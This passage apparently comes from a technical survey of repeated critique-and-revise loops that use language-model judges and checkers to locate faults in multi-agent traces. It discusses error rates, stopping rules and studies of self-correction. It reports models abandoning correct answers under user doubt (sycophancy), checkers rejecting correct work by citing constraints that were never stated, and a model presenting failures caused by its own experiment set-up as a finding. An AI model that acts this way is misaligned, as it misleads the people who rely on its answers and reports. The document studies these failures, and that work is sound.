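A team can estimate a checker's error rates by giving it right and wrong diagnoses of labelled traces and counting how many of each it approves. With 60 of each, the standard errors would be five to six percentage points for the example's rates and about eight for J. The wrong diagnoses should be ones the judge proposed, because a step picked at random is often obviously not the fault. A checker that easily rejects such steps may still approve the judge's plausible errors.

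Wu and colleagues also estimate the two rates without labels. They collect several votes on each answer and assume that the approval counts come from a mixture of two groups, right answers that get mostly approvals and wrong ones that get mostly rejections. Their program then finds the group sizes and error rates that best fit the counts. In fault diagnosis, this method fails if the checkers all overlook the same message, because a wrong diagnosis then gets as many approvals as a right one and the program groups it with the right answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated votes may be correlated and that a checker may err more often on some answers than on others. They use a second statistical model to detect such differences.

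### Approvals that copy each other

If the second and third checkers repeat the first, three approvals provide only as much evidence as one, and the posterior falls from 0.95 to 0.73. This happens when a program sends the same prompt to the same model three times with greedy decoding. Changing the prompt or sampling at random produces different texts, but checkers that read the same trace with the same model may still misread it in the same way.

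Even partial copying makes the checkers' approvals worth much less. Suppose that all the checkers repeat a single verdict in one case out of five and vote independently in the rest. Three approvals are then worth 0.87, or 0.80 if the checkers copy half the time. Adding checkers doesn't solve the problem. With copying in one case out of five, seven unanimous approvals are worth 0.84, slightly less than three. Seven independent checkers would all approve a right diagnosis only 21% of the time, so complete agreement among them is a sign of copying.

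Direct measurements of shared errors in fault diagnosis are hard to find, but *Who Broke the System?* offers indirect evidence. It lists the agent that each of several methods most often blamed wrongly on Who&When. On the long traces, this was the web surfer for four of the five methods. All of them ran on the same small model, and the web surfer is at fault in more than half of these traces, so it is a natural guess, but also one that several checkers would make together. The paper suggests that this happens because agents that retrieve or verify information often act where an earlier mistake first becomes visible, which would affect other models too.

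Different models may share fewer errors, which would help explain why In and colleagues got a slightly better ranking of suspicious steps from three models than from one. But we can't tell from their result how much the models' errors overlapped.

### Checkers that favour their own output

In RAFFLES, the checkers appear to run on the same model as the judge, so each checker evaluates an argument it could have written. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favor their own judgments, and those of models from the same family, even when researchers control for answer quality.

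*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* also gives two possible reasons: models may prefer familiar text, or they may write in the style they consider good.

The size of the bias is harder to establish. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) points out that earlier studies usually found it to be stronger in larger and more capable models, whose answers may be better. Most of those studies used dialogue or summaries, which have no answer key to separate bias from quality. A useful test for a diagnosis loop would compare how often the checker passes wrong arguments from its own model with how often it passes equally wrong ones from another model. If it passes its own model's arguments more often, the difference can't be due to their quality.

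Recent models can also misread the results of their own work. Hong and colleagues report that in one of Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. A single incident can't show whether it would have found the same flaw more easily in someone else's experiment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round of tests, none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard for Epoch's employees.

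A RAFFLES evaluator scores a single argument and is instructed to look for flaws, which may reduce any bias towards its own model's output. Any remaining bias can lower the value of an approval without changing J. Suppose familiarity makes the checker in the earlier example 15 percentage points more likely to approve an item, whether or not the item is correct. Its false acceptance rate rises to 0.45, its false rejection rate falls to 0.05, and J is still 0.5. But one approval now gives a posterior of 0.68 instead of 0.73, and three independent approvals give 0.90 instead of 0.95.

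### AgentLocate: from a vote to a trained judge

AgentLocate, the system that Xia, Gao and colleagues describe in *Who Broke the System?*, uses a weighted vote for fault diagnosis itself. The judge first proposes an agent and a step. Three evaluators then receive the trace, the agents' question and the judge's proposal, and each returns its own agent and step, a reason, and a confidence between 0 and 1. One evaluator has a neutral prompt, one a terse prompt, and one a prompt to collect evidence before deciding. For each agent i and step t, the program adds up the confidence behind that pair:

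A(i, t) = Σ c_h, summed over the evaluators h that chose agent i and step t.

The pair with the largest total wins. The judge has no vote of its own, but its proposal can influence all three evaluators.

Suppose two evaluators choose step 2 with confidence 0.6 each, and a third chooses step 5 with confidence 0.9. If the confidences are added, step 2 wins by 1.2 to 0.9. But Bayes's rule would favour step 5 by four to one if the confidences were calibrated, the evaluators were independent, and steps 2 and 5 were the only possibilities and equally likely beforehand. Adding confidences gives too little weight to an evaluator that has good reason to be sure. With three evaluators whose confidences are all above 0.5, any two that agree will win, so the weights matter only when all three choose different steps. The published comparisons don't include an unweighted vote, so they can't show whether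 weighting by confidence helps.

AgentLocate fine-tunes the judge on its own proposals, the evaluators' answers and reasons, and the winners of the votes from a set of training traces, without human labels. The fine-tuned judge then diagnoses each new trace in a single pass, without evaluators or a vote, so the loop uses extra tokens only during training. With Qwen 2.5 7B on the short traces, the whole procedure, including training, used about 452,000 tokens, compared with 249,000 for a plain judge.

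The experiments are small. Xia and colleagues say they reserved 40% of Who&When for testing, which would be about 50 short traces, but every score on the short traces is a multiple of 1/42, which implies 42 traces. The four groups in their breakdown by length also add up to 42 (11, 10, 10 and 11). By the same reasoning, the long test set has 24 traces. The next table shows how many labelled steps each version found with Qwen when the judge read the trace either all at once or step by step.

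| Version | Short, all at once (of 42) | Short, step by step (of 42) | Long, all at once (of 24) | Long, step by step (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Evaluators' vote | 12 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge trained on human labels | 10 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| Full AgentLocate | 16 | 14 | 4 | 9 |

The paper describes the vote as poor in one place and relatively strong in another, and both descriptions make sense depending on the comparison. The vote trailed the full system in all four settings but beat the untrained judge in three of them, by two to four traces. In the fourth, where long traces were read all at once, the vote found one step fewer than the judge, and the full system found no more than the judge. The vote's best result was 12 of 42. Always answering "step 1" would find about 11, if the test traces resemble the rest of the benchmark.

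Surprisingly, a judge trained on these votes does better than the votes themselves and better than a judge trained on human labels. Xia and colleagues think the evaluators' reasons teach the judge more than labels alone can. The reasons may also teach it to count log entries more accurately, since the evaluators' prompts refer to a numbered log, whereas the all-at-once judge has to count the entries itself. The differences are only four to six traces, so they could also be due to chance.

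The gain also depends on the model. On short traces read all at once, AgentLocate found eight more labelled steps than a plain judge when run with Qwen or GPT-4o, four more with Mistral 7B, and no more with Llama 3.1 8B.

Xia and colleagues recommend three evaluators. They report a large gain from one to three and no consistent improvement beyond that. The counts below are again of labelled steps found in the 42 short traces. They show that the evidence for this recommendation comes mostly from Qwen.

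| Model and reading | 1 evaluator | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all at once | 7 | 16 | 9 | 15 |
| Qwen, step by step | 7 | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| Llama, all at once | 8 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Llama, step by step | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Mistral, all at once | 10 | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| Mistral, step by step | 7 | 7 | 10 | 14 |

Going from one evaluator to three added 18 correct answers across the six rows, 16 of them from Qwen. Llama and Mistral together gained the other two, then eight more going from three evaluators to five. Voting doesn't obviously explain Qwen's drop from 16 to 9 or its return to 15. These changes may come from variation between fine-tuning runs, in which case Qwen's jump from 7 to 16 could also be partly luck.

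Evaluators from a different model did not help on the short traces. With Qwen as the judge reading all at once, Qwen evaluators led to 16 correct answers, GPT-4o evaluators to 13, Llama to 12 and Mistral to 10. The experiment doesn't really test whether different models catch each other's errors, because the evaluators in each panel apparently all ran on one model and could still share errors. The scores also depend on how well Qwen learned from the evaluators' answers, and it may learn more easily from text like its own.

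Repeating the procedure made little difference. A round in these experiments seems to be a full cycle of voting and training, not a second attempt at the same trace. Across three models and both ways of reading, going from one round to three raised correct answers from 65 to 69 out of 252 on the short traces and from 34 to 39 out of 144 on the long ones. The largest single gain was Qwen's on the long traces read all at once, from four to seven out of 24. Xia and colleagues conclude that one round is enough.

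## Why can another round of critique turn a right answer into a wrong one?

A wrong rejection does harm only if the judge acts on it. In the museum run, the correct answer is step 5, where the headcount error occurs. If an evaluator rejects step 5, the judge may switch to step 8, where the low total appears. If the argument for step 8 scores higher, the loop returns step 8, even though a single pass would have returned step 5.

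### Repair against damage

Two probabilities decide whether such losses outweigh the gains. The repair rate, a, is the probability that a revision makes a wrong answer right. The damage rate, d, is the probability that it makes a right answer wrong. Let Q be the share of answers that are right before a round in which the model revises every answer. A share 1 − d of the right answers stays right, and a share a of the wrong ones becomes right, so the new share is

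Q′ = Q(1 − d) + (1 − Q)a.

The change, Q′ − Q, is (1 − Q)a − Qd. The gain and the loss balance when

Q* = a / (a + d).

Another round helps when the share of right answers is below this break-even point, Q*, and hurts when it is above. Each round multiplies the share's distance from Q* by 1 − a − d.

Suppose each round corrects 30% of wrong answers (a = 0.3) and spoils 20% of right ones (d = 0.2). Gains and losses then balance when 60% of answers are right. A model that starts with 80% right answers falls to 70% after one round and 65% after two, while a model that starts with 20% rises to 40% and then 50%. The rates are the same in both cases, but the first model has more right answers to spoil. Revision therefore helps most when first answers are usually wrong.

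*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) covers 29 open-weight models. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and damaged 19.1% of its right ones. On yes/no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B also repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers but damaged only 5.4% of its right ones. Yet the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points while the large one's fell by 1.1, because the small model started with 17.4% of its answers right and the large one with 89.3%.

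Other work on mathematics and reasoning uses the same recursion. *MarkovScale* (2026) treats right and wrong as the two states of a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) notes that a long enough loop ends with mostly right answers if each round is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, even if both are rare. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same limit for each question separately, when the model receives only its latest answer. In RAFFLES, by contrast, the judge receives the history, and the loop returns the candidate with the highest total score, so replacing a right step with a wrong one affects the final answer only if the wrong step scores higher.

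Fault diagnosis also has a lower repair rate than a yes/no task, even when the judge changes its wrong answers equally often. Changing a wrong yes/no answer always makes it right, but a judge that abandons a wrong step in a 50-step trace has 49 others to choose from. If it changes half of its wrong diagnoses and one in five of those changes reaches the labelled step, the repair rate is only 0.1. At that rate, if 22% of first diagnoses are right, about the level of RAFFLES on long traces, another round helps when the damage rate is below 0.35. If half are right, as on short traces, the limit is 0.1. Nobody seems to have published either rate for a diagnosis loop, so we don't know whether RAFFLES is above or below these limits.

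A loop with a checker doesn't revise everything. It revises right answers only when the checker falsely rejects them, with probability ρ₁, and wrong answers only when the checker catches them, with probability 1 − ρ₀. For one round, the recursion becomes

Q′ = Q(1 − ρ₁d) + (1 − Q)(1 − ρ₀)a.

With a false acceptance rate of 0.3 and a false rejection rate of 0.2, the model that starts at 80% rises to 81% instead of falling to 70%. The model that starts at 20% reaches 36% instead of 40%, because the checker accepts some wrong answers. If the checker's discrimination J is zero, the checker reduces repair and damage by the same factor, so accuracy changes more slowly but the break-even share stays the same.

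This version assumes that a falsely rejected answer is no more likely to become wrong than any other. That is probably too optimistic, because the judge also receives a written reason to abandon the answer.

### What forced repair did to small models

Wu and colleagues measured these rates in July 2026 on mathematics, code and tool use, but not on fault diagnosis. They used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and in most settings the same model wrote, checked and repaired the solution. To measure the effect of repair alone, they had the model revise every solution in every round, even when the checker had judged it correct.

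In their most dramatic run, Wu and colleagues limited the first solutions to 256 tokens, which cut many of them off. Two rounds of repair completed these and raised the share of valid solutions from 0.45 to 0.87. From round 3 onwards, the repairer received a copy of the problem with a number or condition altered, and by round 6 validity had fallen to 0.12. The validity of fresh solutions with the same budget stayed between 0.47 and 0.85. Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to repeated rewriting of one candidate. The comparison supports this only if the fresh solutions were also based on the altered problem, since otherwise the alteration itself could explain the difference.

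The table gives the first-round rates in all eight settings and the share of valid answers before and after five forced rounds. GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematics benchmarks, and BFCL tests tool use. In the "altered" settings, the repairer had a corrupted problem statement from the start.

| Setting | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even share | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
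| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.423 | 0.020 | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.875 |
| GSM8K altered, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.320 | 0.786 | 0.289 | 0.700 | 0.116 |
| GSM8K altered, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.000 | 0.909 | 0.000 | 0.875 | 0.075 |
| GSM8K altered, Mistral 7B | 0.014 | 0.862 | 0.015 | 0.507 | 0.047 |
| GSM8K altered, Llama 3 8B | 0.051 | 0.938 | 0.051 | 0.803 | 0.057 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 0.020 | 0.617 | 0.031 | 0.798 | 0.150 |
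| BFCL, single call | 0.147 | 0.615 | 0.192 | 0.812 | 0.372 |
| BFCL, several turns | 0.048 | 0.037 | 0.564 | – | Roughly unchanged |

Results declined in six of the eight settings. Wu and colleagues call harmful repair the rule under stress, but at least four of the six include deliberate sabotage of the repairer, so the count is weak evidence of how often ordinary loops decline. A diagnosis loop could have a milder version of the same mismatch if the judge read a shortened trace while the evaluators read the full one.

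They also report that a stronger checker did not prevent the damage. The checker was a model trained to score solution steps, with a J of 0.805, yet validity on GSM8K still fell from 0.727 to 0.097 after five rounds of forced repair. But forced repair ignores the checker's verdict, so even a good checker could not protect a right answer.

The simple recursion does not always match the measured runs. For Qwen2.5 3B with altered problems, the first-round rates imply that validity should settle near 0.29, but it fell to 0.116. In the undisturbed setting, they imply validity of about 0.94 after five rounds, but it reached only 0.875. The repair rate in that setting dropped from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth, presumably because the easy errors were repaired first. Forecasts based on first-round rates will therefore tend to overestimate validity in later rounds.

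Revising one answer can also succeed where a vote among fresh attempts fails. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a competition problem about repeatedly halving randomly chosen pieces of a stick. Of eleven independent answers, three shared a flawed averaging argument, so a majority vote chose their answer over the right one, which two samples had reached. A chain of revisions replaced the flawed argument with a correct recurrence only at the eleventh and last revision. After further training on refinement, the same model needed only two revisions. RAFFLES usually stops after three rounds, so a judge that improved as slowly as the model did before that training would rarely reach the better argument.

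### How approval can rise while correctness falls

In one of Wu and colleagues' traces, a customer pays for each ten-minute interval, and the first solution correctly divides 150 minutes into 15 intervals and gets 75 dollars. Only four of eight checking votes approve it. The repairer's copy of the problem has 17-minute intervals, so the repairer argues competently for the wrong answer, 40 dollars. The checker still has the original problem, yet six of eight votes approve the new answer.

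In 55% of 500 such problems, a repair made a correct solution wrong at some point, and 24% of those damaging repairs received a majority of the votes. The checker approved damaging repairs often enough that its approval was a poor guide to whether a repair was correct.

If a checker with positive J keeps the same error rates, its pass rate for a batch falls along with the share of right answers. The pass rate can rise as correctness falls only if the error rates change. Suppose 70% of first answers are right, the false acceptance rate is 0.3 and the false rejection rate is 0.2, which gives a pass rate of 65%. If revision lowers the share of right answers to 50% but makes the answers more polished, the false acceptance rate might climb to 0.7 and the false rejection rate fall to 0.1. The pass rate would then rise to 80%.

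A judge may polish its argument for a wrong step instead of choosing another. If the third evaluator objects that somebody replaced the old museum prices, the judge might reply that the team "continued to rely on" them. An evaluator that doesn't reread the later steps carefully may accept that reply.

Repeated checking increases the number of accepted diagnoses even if the diagnoses never change, because each resubmission gives a wrong one another chance to pass. Suppose 20 of 100 diagnoses are right, and the same checker passes 30% of wrong diagnoses and rejects 20% of right ones. In the first round it passes 40 diagnoses, 16 of them right. If the judge resubmits every rejected diagnosis with a new explanation, and the checker's errors are independent each time, the checker will have passed about 72 after three rounds, 20 of them right. The share of accepted diagnoses that are right falls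 from 40% to 27%.

A checker's context can also change how readily it calls a solution wrong. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave three open-weight models correct mathematics solutions to check. The model's input also contained either an earlier exchange in which it had checked and then repaired a different solution or, as a control, an unrelated exchange of similar length. Compared with the control, the check-and-repair exchange lowered the rate of false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording.

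The models had become more reluctant to report errors, but the researchers detected no improvement in their ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. That reluctance isn't always bad, since a manual review of 50 false alarms found that 82% were simply mistaken. But an evaluator that sees earlier repairs could pass more answers, both right and wrong, in later rounds, and the rising scores would look like progress. RAFFLES avoids this risk by withholding the history from its evaluators.

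### Can a model correct itself unaided?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in these questions often look relevant, and a request for review may push the model towards one of them.

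Huang and colleagues found that some of the gains reported in earlier studies depended on the answer key. The program checked each answer against the key and stopped as soon as the answer was right, which set the damage rate to zero. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds without it.

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler kind of criticism in its FlipFlop experiment. A model completed a classification task, and a simulated user then questioned the answer without giving a reason. Over seven tasks, ten models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average. Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because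 most of its original answers were right.

Models from 2025 differ much more from one another. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) repeated the challenge with 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from their counts of changed answers.

| Model and challenge | Right before | Right after | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
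| GPT-5.2, "Are you sure?" | 133 | 67 | 9% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, "You are wrong!" | 133 | 114 | 16% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Are you sure?" | 131 | 132 | 14% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "You are wrong!" | 131 | 49 | 16% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, "Are you sure?" | 169 | 174 | 23% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, "You are wrong!" | 169 | 166 | 35% | 8% |

The same few words badly damaged one model's answers and barely affected another's. The damage rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a team can't assume that a rate measured for one judge applies to another. Zhang found the same sensitivity when testing five revision instructions on yes/no questions, all of which lowered average accuracy across 11 models. The neutral wording did the least harm, and more forceful instructions to switch answers caused more extra errors than extra corrections.

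Even the most recent models show no common pattern in how they respond to challenges. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and compared their answers after each challenge with their answers when the question was simply repeated. On moral judgements, whether a model changed its answer when a user stated the opposite opinion was almost unrelated to whether it did so when a user merely disputed the answer. Opus 5 barely changed under either challenge. The effects were also nearly 40 percentage points larger on questions where a model gave differing answers when asked repeatedly than on questions where its answers all agreed. On arithmetic, which has right answers, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without writing out any work.

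If diagnosis works the same way, critique will sway the judge most on traces where two or three steps could plausibly be at fault. A correct first choice would also be easiest to overturn on those traces.

Some newer results are positive. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that unaided revision raised accuracy for most combinations of five models and several benchmarks. The best results came from logic puzzles in which the model must assign true or false to variables so that a formula holds. These puzzles are hard to solve, but their answers are easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on them rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and revision made none of its right answers wrong. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%, because revision made slightly more right answers wrong than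 wrong answers right.

Stav and colleagues also report a result closer to the situation of a judge on long traces. On very hard multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek V3.1 lost 63% of its initially correct answers, yet its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%. It started with so few correct answers that even a poor reviser could increase the total, and because the questions were multiple choice, some of the corrections will have been lucky guesses. A diagnosis loop could show a similar gain on long traces while discarding most of the correct diagnoses it started with.

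### Diagnosis is the error-finding half

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, separated two skills that self-correction combines, finding a mistake and fixing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions, most of them wrong, to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, with the first mistake, if any, labelled. GPT-4, the best model, located the first mistake or correctly found none 52.87% of the time. The human annotators, who had no special expertise, agreed almost perfectly with one another on the tasks they labelled.

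They then told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. The program went back to that step, had the model write a different one, and let it continue from there. On the shuffled objects, this repaired 43.92% of the wrong answers and turned 6.67% of the right ones wrong, though some of those had rested on faulty steps. At these rates, the recursion gives a rise in accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but a fall from 99% to 92.8%, as Tyen and colleagues also calculate. When the location was chosen at random, the repair rate was only 20.39%.

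Tyen and colleagues found that models could fix mistakes once they knew the location, but had difficulty finding the location themselves. In fault diagnosis the location is the answer, so the loop has to do the harder part, and giving the judge the location would make the loop unnecessary. A critique that rejects step 2 as the location of the fault excludes one candidate, and the judge still has to search the rest of the trace.

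A critique can narrow the search if it cites something checkable. Across the subtasks of one reasoning benchmark, Stav and colleagues found that revision tended to help more on more verifiable tasks (a correlation of 0.65), although other language models rated the verifiability. In a diagnosis, a critique can cite the message that replaced the old prices, but it has no such evidence for the counterfactual claim.

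Better judges may also gain less from another round. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger one did. Its explanation is that the stronger model's remaining errors are deeper. If this holds for diagnosis, a stronger judge starts with more right answers that revision could make wrong, and it corrects a smaller share of its wrong ones.

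### Checkers that agree too readily or reject too much

A checker that agrees too readily lets wrong diagnoses leave the loop before the judge can correct them. A checker that rejects sound diagnoses sends them back for revision, which can introduce errors that a single pass would have avoided.

Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, measures both faults on a task that somewhat resembles diagnosis, because the model must decide whether a causal claim follows from the evidence. The benchmark has 454 short scenarios written by experts, many with traps such as a hidden common cause. Chang scores valid and invalid claims separately instead of combining them into a single accuracy figure.

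On the simplest kind of claim, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96% of the invalid causal links but also 60% of the valid ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected every invalid link and 40% of the valid ones. GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes on either. A test with only invalid links would have made all three models look excellent. These are older models, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the fault than for describing current checkers.

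The harm from over-rejection depends on how good the judge is. If one checker has about Haiku's error rates, 0.04 for false acceptance and 0.6 for false rejection, and a second checker has the two rates swapped, both have a J of 0.36. With a repair rate of 0.3 and a damage rate of 0.2, one round gives the following shares of right answers.

| Which answers the judge revises | Start at 0.80 | Start at 0.20 |
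|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Those the over-critical checker rejects | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Those the over-agreeable checker rejects | 0.82 | 0.29 |

The over-critical checker lowers a good judge's accuracy but is the better choice for a poor judge. Some excess strictness is probably worth having on long traces, where most first diagnoses are wrong, but it is harder to justify on short traces or with a stronger judge.

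Chang also tested how models respond to doubt about their causal judgements. In 304 scenarios, a simulated user told the model that it was probably wrong and should think again, whether or not its answer was correct. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Accuracy before | Repair rate | Damage rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8 | 64.9 | 12.7 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0 | 33.3 | 37.9 | 61.5 |
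| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7 | 100.0 | 75.2 | 27.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6 | 5.4 | 75.8 | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8 | 100.0 | 20.7 | 87.2 |

The recursion reproduces the last column almost exactly. GPT-3.5 began with the lowest accuracy and finished with the highest. GPT-5.2 corrected its wrong answers at five times the rate at which it spoiled its right ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started above 84%, the point at which corrections and new errors balance. Most models resisted a user who argued for the flawed claim, so plain doubt did more harm than a bad argument. In a loop, a low score with a vague critique introduces the same kind of doubt.

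Haiku rejected most valid links and then abandoned most of its own correct judgements when challenged. In RAFFLES, one model seems to play both judge and evaluator, so a model that behaved like Haiku could reject a correct diagnosis as evaluator and then abandon that diagnosis as judge.

As a remedy, Chang proposes a loop in which a separate judge model, acting as evaluator, checks whether the final answer follows from the written reasoning and sends it back if not. After the first failure, the loop prompts the model to be more sceptical, though Chang warns that too strong a tone causes over-rejection again. GPT-5.2 had answered that a claim was "conditional" in 92% of the counterfactual cases, and the loop reduced this. But a wrong argument that is consistent passes this test by design. RAFFLES' evaluators have the same weakness, because they score the soundness of the judge's argument.

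A judge can approve a wrong answer because it checks only what the proposer supplies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines judges of proposed solutions to grid puzzles, where the solver has to infer a rule from examples. In 89 to 100% of the wrong approvals, the judge adopted the proposed rule and tested it on the proposer's own examples, but not on the grid that mattered. A RAFFLES evaluator could make the same mistake by confirming every log entry the judge cites without looking for the one the judge left out. *SLMJury* (2026) finds a milder lean towards approval in its three best small judges, which accepted a wrong answer in 60 to 65% of their errors.

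Over-critical checkers tend to invent requirements. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that rejected correct programs, confidently citing constraints the task had never stated or failures that were only speculative. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's mathematics experiment, Ministral 3 14B reported an error in 69% of the correct solutions before the researchers added any context. The two Qwen models did so in 19% and 23%.

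In Luo and colleagues' reruns of RAFFLES, the evaluators seem to have approved nearly every first proposal, even though the instruction to look only for flaws should push them towards rejection. The wording of a prompt evidently doesn't determine whether a checker will approve or reject too readily.

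## When should the loop stop?

RAFFLES stops when a candidate's total score exceeds 350 or when the rounds run out. Other loops use different rules, and the choice matters because another round can replace a right answer with a wrong one. No published experiment seems to compare stopping rules on fault diagnosis, so the results in this section come from mathematics, code, tool use, images and simulated household tasks.

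### Four simple rules and what they assume

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds. It assumes that every trace needs about the same amount of revision. In the museum run, a judge that correctly identifies the wrong headcount as the fault in round 1 would get as many further rounds as one that starts by blaming the old price list, though more rounds can't improve the first judge's diagnosis and could make it worse.

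Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *SVR*, show that stopping after a fixed number of turns can work badly. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5 2B, to solve mathematics problems over several turns and to judge its own answer at each turn. When they made it continue for ten turns on GSM8K, 79.8% of its answers were right at the first turn, 68.2% at the second and 73.6% at the tenth. Yet at some point it gave the right answer to 92.5% of the problems. Across seven benchmarks, the best fixed number of turns was one for four benchmarks and eight, nine or ten for the others.

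A confidence threshold lets the number of rounds vary, but it assumes that a given score means the same thing on every trace and in every round. It also assumes that the judge's revisions improve low-scoring answers, which depends on the judge rather than the score.

Another rule stops the loop when the judge gives the same answer twice. This works if wrong answers are less stable than right ones. In RAFFLES, however, the judge kept the same wrong answer through every round on 10 of the 58 long Who&When traces. On those ten, this rule would have stopped the loop after round 2 with a wrong answer.

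A loop can also stop as soon as enough of its checkers approve the answer, for instance a majority. This works only if the checkers can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the evaluators in Luo and colleagues' reruns of RAFFLES apparently could barely do so.

### Revise only while the expected gain is positive

None of these rules takes account of what the next revision is likely to do. Wu and colleagues propose a rule, VRR-Stop, that does. Let b be the probability that the current answer is right. If b takes the place of the share of right answers in the earlier recursion, with a again the repair rate and d the damage rate, the expected gain from another round is

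G = (1 − b)a − bd.

The loop should revise only while (1 − b)a is greater than bd, where b is the chance that the current answer is right, a is the chance that another round repairs a wrong answer, and d is the chance that it damages a right one. With a = 0.3, d = 0.1 and b = 0.85, the expected change is 0.15 × 0.3 − 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.045 − 0.085 = −0.04. Another round would lower the chance of a right answer by four percentage points, so the loop should stop, even though this judge is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to damage a right one.

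The gain is zero when b equals a / (a + d), which is 0.75 here. The loop should continue while the belief b is below that value and stop when it is above.

The program has to estimate b. It starts with the usual share of first answers that are right, uses Bayes's rule to update that figure with the checkers' votes, and adjusts it again after each revision. Suppose a judge is right on 20% of long traces at first, and three independent checkers each have a false acceptance rate of 0.3 and a false rejection rate of 0.2. Let a and d both be 0.1, which puts the break-even belief at 0.5. If two of the three checkers approve the first diagnosis, b rises from 0.20 to 0.34, so the judge should revise. The revision raises b slightly, to 0.37. If two of the three then approve the second diagnosis, b reaches 0.54 and the loop should stop.

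The same vote leads to a different decision in each round because the second diagnosis starts from a higher prior belief. This reasoning fails if the judge resubmits the same step and the same checkers misread it the same way, because the second vote then adds no evidence.

The rule considers only the next round, so it can stop too early when the first revision is likely to do harm but a second would more than make up for it. It also relies on repair and damage rates measured earlier. In one run, Wu and colleagues cut the first solutions short and altered the repairer's copy of the problem from round 3. After two rounds, 87% of the answers were right, but the final figure under their rule was 69%. Rates measured in round 1 could not reflect the later change.

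### Why one threshold can't suit every loop

The break-even belief depends on the judge's two rates, which vary widely. Wu and colleagues found a break-even belief of 0.954 for Qwen2.5 3B on ordinary GSM8K problems and 0.289 when the same model worked from an altered copy of the problem. In some other settings it was close to zero.

An answer with an 85% chance of being right should therefore get another round in the first setting but be left alone in the second. A threshold of 0.85 would stop the loop a little too early in the first setting. It would do much more harm in the second, because it would send answers with a belief of 0.5 or 0.7 to a repairer that makes most right answers wrong. Better checkers make the estimate of b more accurate, but they don't change the value of b at which revision stops helping.

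Wu and colleagues compared several rules on 500 GSM8K problems in the altered setting. The checker voted eight times on each answer, and the loop could make up to five repairs.

| Rule | Share of right answers | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.700 | 0 |
| Stop when a majority of votes approve | 0.690 | 0.92 |
| Stop when at least 85% of votes approve | 0.562 | 1.92 |
| One repair every time | 0.246 | 1 |
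| Five repairs every time | 0.116 | 5 |
| Expected gain, with estimated rates | 0.722 | 0.72 |
| Expected gain, with true rates | 0.694 | 0.89 |

With eight votes, the 85% threshold requires at least seven approvals. The checker approved right answers in about 82% of its votes, so if the votes are independent, only 57% of right answers get seven or more. The loop sends the other 43% to be repaired, and most of them come back wrong. A majority rule needs only five approvals, which about 96% of right answers get, so it did less damage in this setting.

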